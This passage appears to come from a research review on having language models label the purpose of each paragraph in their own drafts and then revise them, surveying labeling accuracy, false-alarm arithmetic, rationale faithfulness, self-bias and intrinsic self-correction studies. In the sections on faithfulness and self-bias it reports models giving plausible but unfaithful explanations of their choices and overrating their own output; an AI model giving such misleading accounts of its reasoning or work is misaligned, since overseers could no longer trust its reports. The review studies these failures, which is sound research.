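Another possible explanation is that the models can interpret the text but lack the rules for labeling it. Annotators study a manual that defines, for example, the boundary between "explanation" and "causal". Li and Carenini listed the 17 relations in their prompt without defining them. Sadallah and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the full manual and three completely labeled introductions, and told it to choose the move before the step. These fuller instructions may account for part of the difference in results.

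Sediqin and Argamon (2026) argue in *RAG-RST* that labeled examples teach a model the labeling convention. For each pair of text units, their system finds similar pairs that experts have labeled and shows them to a small Llama model before it answers. The F1 for relations was 0.738 with no examples, 0.728 with 20, 0.788 with 50, and 0.771 with 70. Sediqin and Argamon reason that if the examples were extra evidence about the pair, more would always help. I don't find this convincing, because the later examples are less similar to the pair and could distract the model.

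The scores also need caution, because the two tests are probably not equally hard. If they were, it would be surprising for a small Llama model with no examples to outperform GPT-5-mini by such a margin. Sediqin and Argamon's score of 0.674 for complete trees also can't be compared directly with the much lower score of Gessler and Zeldes's best parser, because Sediqin and Argamon count more generously, giving credit for single units as well as for groups.

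Other experiments suggest that examples help when they cover the whole label set. Li and Carenini asked GPT-5-mini which of four functions the word "otherwise" served in a passage. Its accuracy was 36% with the labels alone, 44% with definitions, and 72% with definitions and one example of each function. Turk and colleagues gave Claude only four examples for 17 labels, and its accuracy fell from 40.9% to 39.9%. With eight examples, most of them for the six labels that were hardest for Claude, accuracy fell to 34.7%.

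Good instructions don't guarantee accurate labels either. *On the Influence of Discourse Relations in Persuasive Texts* (Turk, Kaspar and Kosseim, 2025) tested four models with ten prompts each. Most of the prompts included definitions, and some included examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. Each of the 40 combinations labelled 126 passages, choosing from 22 discourse relations. Averaged over the prompts, the models' F1 scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.35. These were older models, and the passages came from an annotation manual, which tends to include difficult cases. The F1 measure also counted rare relations as heavily as common ones.

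In the loop, every intent type should have a definition and at least one example. The eight paragraph types already have short definitions, but a definition such as "explain something or give background" leaves the model to draw much of the boundary between that type and "definition" or "cause-effect".

### Typical errors

Li and Carenini found that models chose "elaboration", the most common label, too often, and Gessler and Zeldes found the same. The label is easy to overuse because most sentences add something to the one before, whatever else they do. Li and Carenini also found that GPT-5-mini confused elaboration with conjunction, and cause with explanation. Claude did worst on concession, explanation, frame, mode, organization and reformulation, with an F1 below 0.15 for each.

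The paragraph intent "exposition" could easily become a catch-all, since it already accounts for about half the paragraphs in some models' reports. A labeler that overuses it will miss faults. Suppose a paragraph was meant to evaluate a method. If it only describes the method, "exposition" is the correct label and exposes the problem. If it does evaluate the method but the model still labels it exposition, the revision loop may try to repair a sound passage.

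Relations are also harder to identify without a linking word. In an example from Gessler and Zeldes, "We are dealing with real entrepreneurs" is followed by "There are a lot of them". The experts labeled the second sentence an elaboration, but one of the trained parsers labeled it "topic", a category that includes problems and their solutions. Gessler and Zeldes suggest that the word "dealing" may have caused the error.

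Differences between languages also suggest that linking words help. Claude scored 64% on the Thai collection, where most relations have explicit linking words, and 28% on Nigerian Pidgin, which uses fewer of them. Every system Gessler and Zeldes tested on GUM was better at identifying which units belong together when a linking word was present.

This is a problem for revision, because the passages that most need attention may lack clear links. Misleading links could also hide faults. For example, a labeler that relied on linking words might find nothing wrong with Giora's passage about the fly in the soup.

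Finally, models don't always give the same answer twice. When Turk, Kaspar and Kosseim ran each of their 40 combinations a second time, the share of identical answers ranged from 71% for GPT-4o to 91% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. So if a loop labels a draft, revises it and labels it again, some labels will change even where the text is the same.

### From clauses to whole paragraphs

The accuracy figures for discourse relations probably understate how well a model can label paragraphs. A model may have to infer a relation from the few words in two clauses, whereas a paragraph gives much more evidence of its purpose and there are fewer types to choose from. GPT-5.5's results on moves and steps support this, though it was also newer than most of the models in the relation tests and had better instructions.

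But a coarse label is easier only if the question concerns the passage itself. The loop also has to check whether the paragraph belongs where it is, which depends on the document's structure. The clause-level studies are more worrying on this point. On the newspaper articles, Gessler and Zeldes's trained parsers correctly identified 91 to 94% of groups of two units. For groups of 9 to 16 units, roughly the size of a paragraph, the best of the parsers they compared identified only 59%.

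Li and Carenini also had models put shuffled sentences back in order. GPT-5-mini restored the exact order of 76% of short everyday stories, but only 18% of a set of US National Science Foundation abstracts. It never restored the exact order of a text longer than 17 sentences. Finding one misplaced paragraph in an otherwise orderly draft should be easier, and some texts have more than one good order. Still, the results suggest that models track local connections better than the plan of a long document.

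A model may have further problems when it labels its own draft. Sadallah and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label introductions written by people, by other models and by GPT-5.5 itself, but they checked its accuracy only on the human ones. Its own text might be easier to label, since generated introductions follow the standard pattern more closely. But Sadallah and colleagues cite evidence that models are also biased toward the standard order when they analyze moves. A model with this bias would tend to give a misplaced paragraph the label expected at that position, which would hide the fault.

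### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate labeler can direct most of a loop's effort to the wrong paragraphs, because most paragraphs in a usable draft are sound. Suppose that a draft has 20 paragraphs and 3 of them are misplaced. The labeler flags 80% of the misplaced paragraphs and 20% of the sound ones. On average, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 misplaced paragraphs | 2.4 | 0.6 |
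| 17 sound paragraphs | 3.4 | 13.6 |

Of the 5.8 flags, 2.4 are right, or about 41%.

The rates in this example are invented, but not especially pessimistic. Suppose the loop flags a paragraph whenever its label differs from the intent the model saved before writing it. If the labeler is right 69% of the time, as GPT-5.5 was on the ten steps, the loop will wrongly flag about 31% of the paragraphs that do what the model planned, or about 5 of the 17 sound ones. With GPT-5.5's 90% accuracy on the three moves, it would wrongly flag fewer than 2, but the coarser labels would also miss more of the real faults.

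A loop that revises every paragraph the labeler flags would rewrite 3.4 sound paragraphs along with 2.4 misplaced ones. If every repair succeeds, the draft improves overall only when the average unnecessary rewrite does less than about 70% as much harm as a successful repair does good. If only half of the repairs succeed, the limit is about 35%. Many unnecessary rewrites will be harmless, but moving a sound paragraph can damage its neighbors, for instance by putting a term before its definition.

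Flags are less likely to be right in later rounds. If the first round repairs every misplaced paragraph it flagged (2.4 on average) and damages nothing, an average of 0.6 remain. At the same rates, the labeler would then flag about 0.5 misplaced paragraphs and 3.9 sound ones, so only 11% of the flags would be right. The loop would also be unlikely to stop by itself, because a draft of 20 sound paragraphs has about a 1% chance of getting through a round without a flag if the errors are independent.

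One remedy is to label the draft several times and act only when the labels agree. If a flag required agreement between two independent labelers with the same rates, they would flag 1.9 misplaced paragraphs and 0.7 sound ones, and 74% of the flags would be right. Real labelers are not independent because they make some of the same errors, such as overusing "elaboration", so the gain would be smaller.

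Turk, Kaspar and Kosseim tried something similar with their nine best combinations of model and prompt. Accepting any relation that at least five of the nine chose gave an F1 of 0.45, and requiring all nine to agree raised it to 0.74. But in a separate set of 2,064 passages, at least five agreed on 1,281, and all nine agreed on only 204. A revision loop can leave many paragraphs unchanged, but a rule this strict would also leave most of the misplaced ones where they are.

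Disagreement between models can also indicate that experts would disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers general text labeling, experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts that the models mostly labeled alike, but only 60% of the time on texts that divided the models. A paragraph whose repeated labelings conflict may therefore have no single correct label, and the conflict alone is not a good reason to rewrite it.

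## Justifying the labels

After labeling a paragraph, the model gives a reason for its choice. The reason matters most for a broad label such as "exposition". If the reason is that the paragraph explains why neap tides come at half moon, anyone can look for that explanation, and may find that the paragraph only mentions the half moon.

But a model that has already chosen the label "exposition" can nearly always find a reason for it. Writing that reason may make a wrong label look better supported and make the model less likely to change it. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is stronger for paragraph intents, so the evidence comes from other tasks.

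### When a reason is a useful check

A rationale helps to catch wrong labels only if they are harder to justify than right ones. Suppose 69% of the labels are right, as GPT-5.5's were on Swales's ten steps, and the model writes a convincing reason for 95% of the right labels and 80% of the wrong ones. A label with a convincing reason then has a 73% chance of being right, up from 69%. If the model must also quote the sentence that serves the stated purpose, and can still do so convincingly for 95% of the right labels but only 40% of the wrong ones, the chance rises to 84%. The 95%, 80% and 40% rates are invented, but they show why it is better to ask for specific evidence than for a general explanation.

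The order of the label and the reason also matters. With t for the type and r for the rationale, the two orders are:

- Label first: the model draws t from P(t | x, y₀), then r from P(r | x, y₀, t).
- Reason first: the model draws r from P(r | x, y₀), then t from P(t | x, y₀, r).

If the model writes the label before the reason, the reason cannot improve the label and can only help the later critique. Zhao and colleagues put the label first in their tags, so a loop that copies their format will collect reasons for choices the model has already made.

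Putting the reason first does not fully solve the problem, since the model may lean toward one answer before it writes anything. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) calls this "hypothesis lock-in". In its idealized account, the model draws a first guess from the question alone, and everything it writes afterwards is more likely to agree with that guess than to contradict it.

Real models are less rigid. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) looked for the point in a model's written reasoning after which its choice of direction no longer changed. This point typically came around the middle, after the preferred direction had changed six times on average. The first half therefore seems to contain real deliberation. The second half looks more like a defense of the choice, since the model named a direction as its answer 29 times before the choice was settled and 1,751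 times after.

Written reasoning can also make a model too certain. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a model pick the less harmful of two responses. Its probabilities were reasonably accurate when it answered directly, but close to 0 or 1 when it reasoned in writing first, because by then it had usually stated its choice. Anthropic got better results by limiting the post-reasoning probabilities to between 40% and 60%. If a loop uses the model's confidence to decide which paragraphs to revise, it should probably measure that confidence before the model writes its rationale.

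### Whether explanations reflect the model's choices

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests this by checking whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. For example, a model used a patient's profile to predict whether the patient had heart disease, then explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀), where A₀ is their accuracy without the explanation and A₁ is their accuracy with it. This is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation provides.

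Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, a model's own explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37% of the possible improvement. They helped more than explanations from other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. So models seem to have some information about their own choices that an outsider lacks.

However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it swerved, which again killed the men.

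These tasks had two possible answers and mostly a short list of relevant facts. A paragraph's purpose depends on its wording and the paragraphs around it, so its label may be harder to explain faithfully. Rationales are therefore some evidence of how the model chooses labels, but a sizeable minority may be badly misleading and still sound sensible.

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, are more skeptical. They argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to that process. The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found over outside explainers counts against the strongest version of this claim. Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that asking for an explanation can change the answer, so a labeler that has to justify its labels may choose different ones.

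They also criticize deleting the sentence the rationale relies on and labeling the paragraph again, a test that would be easy to add to the loop. If the label stays the same, the rationale may have been unfaithful. But models sometimes still predict a text's sentiment after researchers remove every emotional word, and a paragraph with a missing sentence may be odd enough to affect the label for other reasons.

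### Why an unfaithful reason can still help

A rationale can include a claim about why the model chose a label, such as "I chose this label because of the first sentence," which is hard to verify. It can also describe the paragraph itself, and anyone can check a claim like "The first sentence states what a neap tide is." That claim may be true and useful even if the model really chose "definition" because definitions often come early in a report.

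Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend treating explanations as arguments for people to assess, but warn that it is unsafe to act on an unfaithful one. This warning applies most clearly to someone who uses the rationales to predict or repair the labeler, for instance by rewriting the definition of a type the model seems to misunderstand. For revision, however, the reason only has to be true of the paragraph being revised.

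Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. The person or model checking the rationale should therefore compare it with the quoted text and ignore how well it reads.

*CriticGen* (2026) provides some direct evidence that written reasons help revision. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to score an answer, give a reason for the score, suggest a change and rewrite the answer. The model's rewrites succeeded 73.5% of the time. Leaving the reasons out of the training data lowered the rate to 60.5%, about the same as leaving out the suggestions (61.6%). The comparison did not require the reasons to be faithful. But the model had learned from examples how to use a reason, and a model that is only told to justify itself might gain less.

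A weak reviser may also fail to make good use of a well-argued reason. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) found that larger critics did not reliably produce larger improvements. Given identical critiques, larger revisers followed them more closely and improved the text more.

### Attachment to earlier answers

The reasons to expect a model to defend its draft rather than examine it come largely from how models treat their own earlier output. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a given city, then asked it for a final answer. The second request either showed or hid the model's first answer, and in some conditions it included advice from a fictitious second model. They ran 2,000 questions through 36 variations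 of this procedure.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. With the answer visible and no advice, Gemma never changed it. When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, the effect disappeared, with rates of 31.3% when the answer was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible. This suggests a bias toward its own answer in particular. GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less often when the first answer was visible.

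Models don't always stick to their earlier answers. In an easier task, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two numbers was even and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed 74.5% of the replaced answers, compared with 8.8% of its own. So models can drop an answer that is plainly wrong, but it is seldom as clear whether a paragraph is exposition or cause-effect.

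*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same mistake, such as "1 + 1 = 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer, and measures how often the model corrects it. The "blind spot" is 1 − (success rate on the model's errors / success rate on the user's errors). For example, a model that corrects 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 models was 64.5%.

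This figure overstates the problem for the revision loop. The models were continuing an answer that already contained a mistake, and nobody asked them to review it. All 14 were also non-reasoning models, which answer without first writing out extended reasoning. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes to training data full of corrections. When he took mistakes that models had made and missed in their normal output and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8% of them. Many of the rest may be errors that the models could not recognize in anyone's text.

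A model can also overrate its own text without seeing how it wrote that text. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-bias as the average difference between a model's score for its own output and the true score. On a 25-point scale for translations from Yoruba to English, GPT-4 scored its first drafts about 8 points higher than a human rater did, and Gemini about 10 points higher. The gap grew over repeated rounds of revision.

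Some of this may be inability, since a model that reads Yoruba badly will miss errors whoever made them. But GPT-4 and Gemini scored another system's translations too low. After each model paraphrased them in its own style, its scores became more generous relative to their quality, which had fallen. Xu and colleagues already hid earlier rounds from the models during feedback, so a fresh session may not remove a preference for familiar prose. These models are old, and the largest Llama 2 model was the least biased in its family, so current models may do better.

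Earlier labels might affect later ones too. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, planted a "yes" or "no" as a model's answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and then asked a different question about the same thing, such as whether it is physically demanding. The planted answer shifted the second answer in all 22 open-weight models tested, though not always in the same way. In one model, a new system prompt reversed how it used the earlier answer. Suppressing a single pattern in the model's internal activity removed most of the effect, but this requires access to the model's weights. Armstrong did not test the labeling of texts, but the results suggest that calling paragraph 3 an argument could affect the label for paragraph 4.

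This evidence doesn't show that models defend their choices just as people do. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested seven models for confirmation bias and escalation of commitment, the tendency to persist with a failing choice. On average, all seven leaned slightly away from the human pattern on both. With only five test items per bias, neither result was significant after correction for multiple tests. Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma gave about the right weight to advice that agreed with its answer.

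### Revising with and without a written critique

If writing reasons helps a model examine its draft, revisions that follow a written critique should be better than revisions made directly. *Constitutional AI* (2022) compared the two. A model answered requests designed to provoke harmful responses, then revised each answer to make it less harmful, either after writing a critique or without one. A second model, trained on human judgments, scored the results.

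For small models, writing a critique first generally made revisions less harmful. For larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, critiques always helped slightly, but the difference was barely noticeable. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original answers. A capable model may have needed only the instruction to remove harmful content. "Make this more coherent" is a much vaguer instruction, so a critique that identifies the paragraph and the fault might matter more.

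*CriticGen* is consistent with the result for small models, since leaving out the reasons hurt a model with only 4 billion parameters. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (Chacón Menke and Phan, 2025) is a closer successor. It repeated the critique and revision steps with four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, first removing their tendency to refuse requests and then testing them on 90 harmful prompts. Every revision followed a critique, so the study can't show what the critique added, but it shows how the critique step fails.

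Two models based on Llama improved the most. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 often missed the harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often found the harmful content but added warnings instead of removing it. Yet all four did fairly well on multiple-choice safety questions, so Chacón Menke and Phan conclude that the models had relevant knowledge that they did not always apply in open-ended critiques. A model might likewise be able to explain what a definition is and still approve a paragraph that should contain one but doesn't.

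### Choosing a design for the loop

The simplest precaution is to label the draft in a new session that doesn't include the conversation in which the model wrote it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and had the same model review them under four conditions. F1 is here out of 100:

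| Review | All pieces | Documents only |
|---|---|---|
| New session, draft only | 28.6 | 24.5 |
| Same session, one review | 27.1 | 22.3 |
| New session, draft and original request | 23.8 | 17.4 |
| Same session, second review | 21.7 | 19.2 |

The new session clearly outperformed only a second review in the same session. Its advantage over a single review in the same session could be due to chance, which Song noted in a correction after excluding a run with unverifiable records. Even the best condition found, on average, only 1.4 of the 5 planted errors in each piece and reported 3.1 findings that matched none of them. Starting a new session takes little effort and is worth doing, but it won't make up for a reviewer's poor ability to find errors.

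The labeler also must not see the intents that the model saved before it wrote the draft. If the labeler sees that a paragraph was supposed to be a definition, it may justify that label instead of describing the text. The loop should therefore compare the labels with the saved intents in a separate, later step. For the same reason, the labeler should see the whole draft but not the labels it has already given to other paragraphs. Both precautions follow from the evidence on earlier answers, but neither has been tested directly.

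Another option is to present the draft as someone else's work. This removed the attachment in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, and Tsui's models corrected far more planted errors when the errors came from the user. The model may then be too critical, as GPT-4 and Gemini were when they underrated another system's translations. Tsui also found that adding the word "Wait" after a model's mistake reduced the blind spot by 89%. But every answer in that test contained an error, so the result doesn't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct label.

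Asking for the best case against each label would counteract the model's tendency to defend its first choice, but could easily overcorrect. When Gemma's first answer was hidden from it, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have. Even when the researchers described the adviser as right only 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss, Gemma usually switched if its confidence in its answer was below 77%. An objection generated on demand may be just as uninformative. It would be fairer to ask for the best case for and against every plausible type, with a quotation for each, and only then choose. This procedure also appears to be untested for intents.

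The last option is to have a second model do the labeling or check the reasons. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) concludes that self-correction gets worse when the critic shares the writer's blind spots, and that discussion among several models helps only if they are genuinely different. Debates among models do not consistently beat simpler single-model methods.

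Feedback from a separate critic can at least keep revisions shorter. In *HelpSteer3* (2025), a Llama-based model that revised answers using its own feedback lengthened them from about 2,200 to 3,590 characters. With feedback from a model trained to give it, the revised answers averaged 2,320 characters and had similar quality scores.

A critic may also benefit from something to compare the draft with. In an example from *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a model approved a faulty mathematical solution when it judged it directly, but found the error after studying a correct solution. Reports have no single correct version, but the loop could show the checker a sound paragraph of the same type before asking whether the draft's paragraph serves the same purpose.

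## Correcting a draft without outside feedback

After the model has labeled its paragraphs and given its reasons, it still has to find and fix the faults in its draft. In the simplest version of the loop, it does this without outside feedback, which is called intrinsic self-correction. Researchers have disagreed since 2023 about whether this works, partly because they tested it on different tasks. None of the main experiments covered the order or purpose of paragraphs in a long document, so whether their results apply here depends largely on which of the tested tasks resemble that one.

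### The early evidence, 2023 to 2024

Much of the later work builds on a procedure that Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Self-Refine*. One model, M, does everything, with a different prompt for each step:

1. Draft: y₀ = M(x).
2. Feedback: fₜ = M(x, yₜ).
3. Refine: yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ).

Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback contains a stop signal, for at most four rounds. When the model refines a draft, its input includes all its earlier drafts and feedback, so it can avoid repeating mistakes. The prompts include examples of feedback that points to a particular phrase and proposes a change. For a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, the feedback was that the code was slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better.

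GPT-4 improved on all seven tasks, but by very different amounts:

| Task | First answer | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing an acronym | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Writing a sentence with 20 to 30 required concepts | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
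| Solving mathematics problems | 92.9 | 93.1 |

For dialogue, sentiment and acronyms, a version's score is how often a judge preferred it. The judges were either people who didn't know which version was which or GPT-4, whose choices matched people's 68 to 82% of the time. The gains were large on these tasks, which are the most like ordinary writing.

Performance on math problems hardly improved because the model couldn't detect its own errors. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems. The gain rose to more than 5 points when an outside source identified the incorrect answers.

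Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) then argued against the method in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. They noticed that some earlier studies reporting gains on reasoning tasks had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With this stopping rule, GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 95.5% to 97.5%. Without the correct answers, it fell to 91.5% after one round of revision and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on multiple-choice questions about common sense, where the wrong options often seem plausible to a model that has just been prompted to question its answer.

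Huang and colleagues raised two further objections that apply to the revision loop. The first is that revision takes extra computation, because the model produces several answers. A fair comparison is therefore with self-consistency, in which the model answers the same question several times and takes the most common answer. With nine responses each, self-consistency scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and a method in which copies of the model debated one another scored 83.0%.

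The second objection is that revision may only make up for a poor first prompt. Madaan and colleagues reported that revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0 on the task with required concepts. When Huang and colleagues put better instructions into the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1. A test of the revision loop should therefore include a model that gets the same advice about structure before it starts writing, which is how Zhao and colleagues got their gains.

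*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 critical survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, similarly found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves in general tasks. The exceptions were tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing one, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can check the names one at a time. Models could usually revise well when they had reliable feedback, so the bottleneck was producing that feedback.

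The loop also needs the model to choose between its draft and its revision. To test this skill, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a model write several answers to a question in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, then compared the answer it picked as best with one picked at random. In 54 of 56 tests, the model's choice was not significantly better than the random one. On the instruction-following test, which is the most like writing, the largest Llama 3 model's choices averaged 6.46 out of 10, compared with 6.32 for random ones.

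The models may still have had some ability to choose between answers. The instruction test had only 160 items, and answers that a model samples in the same way may be too similar for the choice to matter. A draft and its revision may differ more. But a loop that keeps a revision whenever the model prefers it relies on an ability that these models seldom showed.

The scores in these results are out of date because they come from older models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. The objections about cost, prompts and feedback remain more relevant. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, found that work on intrinsic self-correction had become rare. Nearly all the new systems for revising outputs base their critiques on an outside signal, such as a search result or the result of running the code.

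### Which tasks benefit from a second pass

The most useful recent study of unaided correction is Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* It covers five models and groups tasks by what a second pass could contribute:

- **Checking:** the model can compare its answer with explicit conditions. The clearest case is Boolean satisfiability (SAT), in which the model sets variables to true or false so that every condition on a list holds.
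- **Rethinking:** the model can go through a long chain of reasoning again. The tests were BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, many of them also checkable, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which require expert knowledge.
- **Getting a second opinion:** there are many plausible moves, and the model can compare its first choice with others. The tests were Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. In Codenames, the model gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others.

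For SAT and the games, the model saw the task and its first answer and wrote a revised one. For BBEH and HLE, it wrote a separate critique before revising. It received no tools, correct answers or human comments. In the results below, bold marks a statistically significant gain:

| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
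| SAT (%) | **34.6 → 65.0** | **75.6 → 93.6** | **78.6 → 92.7** | **60.7 → 82.9** | **97.0 → 100** |
| BBEH, open answers (%) | **17.0 → 25.7** | **28.8 → 31.9** | **35.3 → 47.0** | **38.2 → 43.4** | **80.9 → 82.3** |
| BBEH, multiple choice (%) | 27.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 34.5 | **39.0 → 42.8** | **42.0 → 47.8** | 84.0 → 85.1 |
| HLE (%) | 9.5 → 12.5 | 11.0 → 13.5 | **13.5 → 20.0** | **16.5 → 23.5** | 34.2 → 35.4 |
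| Wordle (0 to 1) | 0.02 → 0.00 | **0.31 → 0.37** | 0.04 → 0.06 | **0.09 → 0.28** | 0.42 → 0.44 |
| Hangman (%) | 34.2 → 35.8 | 42.9 → 43.8 | **42.5 → 51.7** | 46.7 → 48.8 | 55.8 → 58.3 |
| Codenames (points) | 1.18 → 1.22 | 0.99 → 0.89 | 0.95 → 1.03 | **1.20 → 1.29** | **1.89 → 2.07** |

The Gemini Pro column combines two versions, because Google withdrew the first one during the study.

Revision raised 31 of the 35 scores, 19 of them significantly, so the blanket claim that models can't correct themselves no longer holds. On SAT, revision removed about 66% of the errors on average and made correct answers wrong in at most 2.1% of all problems. On BBEH and HLE, it made correct answers wrong in up to 13.25% of all questions.

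Stav and colleagues also had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 score 23 types of BBEH problem for how easily someone could verify an answer and how much reasoning the problems required. The average gain from revision had a rank correlation of 0.65 with verifiability and 0.54 with reasoning, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. It had almost no correlation with first-pass accuracy (0.05), so the easily verified problems were not simply the ones with more room to improve.

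Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points and counting objects gained 10.1. Among the types that scored low on both qualities, movie recommendations lost 4.3 points, recognizing sarcasm lost 3.4 and judging cartoon captions gained 0.3. Individually, four of the five models show a weaker correlation with verifiability, as low as 0.13 for Gemini 3 Pro, while Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a slightly stronger one of 0.68. The verifiability scores are also only ratings by two models, though the ratings largely agreed.

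Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse at Codenames after changing 98.7% of its clues. Stav and colleagues conclude that it replaced its first ideas almost automatically, even when they were good. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85.0% of its clues and improved significantly. A high rate of change is therefore a warning sign, but revision can still help if the new clues are better on average.

The study leaves some of the older objections unanswered. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with drawing several answers using the same amount of compute. They checked that the revision prompts contained no new information about the task, but the SAT revision prompt included an instruction to check each condition in turn, which the first prompt lacked. Adding that instruction to the first prompt might have produced some of the gain without revision.

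They also excluded long-form writing, summarization and programming, because the standards for judging these are less clear. The study is therefore good evidence that checkability matters, but it contains no direct evidence about reports.

### The condition for a net gain

Revision can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones, and the balance depends on how many of each there are at the start. Let a be the share of first answers that are right. The repair rate r is the share of wrong answers that revision makes right, and the damage rate d is the share of right answers that it makes wrong. After revision, the right answers are those that survived plus those the model repaired:

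new accuracy = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

Subtracting a gives the change:

change = (1 − a)r − ad

So revision helps only if r is greater than d × a/(1 − a). Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave an equivalent formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, and Reitich (2026) worked out the break-even condition in *Correction and Corruption*. The equation is simple arithmetic and makes no assumption about how models revise.

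The factor a/(1 − a) grows quickly. If revision damages 5% of right answers, the repair rate needed to break even is:

| Right at the start | Repair rate needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 90% | 45% |
| 95% | 95% |

Real results follow the same pattern. In the table below, the Claude figures come from Stav and colleagues, and the Llama figures come from Zhang (2026), *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* BoolQ is a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages.

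| Model and test | Right at start (a) | Repair rate (r) | Damage rate (d) | Repair rate needed | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 74% | 0% | 0% | +17.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 19.6% | 37.9% | 20.4% | −0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 12.4% | 77.3% | 9.6% | +2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 4.0% | +25.5 |
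| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 45.6% | −1.1 |

On the BBEH multiple-choice questions, Claude changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Its score fell by only half a percentage point, although more than a quarter of the answers had switched between right and wrong. On SAT, it changed 17.9% from wrong to right and none from right to wrong.

A model can revise very poorly and still end up with more correct answers, as Claude did on HLE. It lost 17 of its 22 correct answers and gained 22 others, which looks more like answering again from scratch than correcting mistakes.

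The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one was far less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. Its accuracy still fell because it started with so many right answers. The smaller model's large gain may partly reflect a poor first attempt, since Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% on the same test for an earlier Llama model of the same size.

Before-and-after totals alone don't show how often a model repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Reitich applied this distinction to Huang and colleagues' result for GPT-4, which fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183. GPT-4 may have repaired none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17. A test of the revision loop should therefore record whether each paragraph got better or worse, as well as the score of the whole report.

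The wording of the prompt affects both the repair rate and the damage rate. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts with Llama3-8B. Asking the question again gave an average repair rate of 29.3% and a damage rate of 9.1%. Encouraging the model to trust its answer lowered these to 14.6% and 3.8%. Telling it to look for errors raised them to 48.7% and 32.2%.

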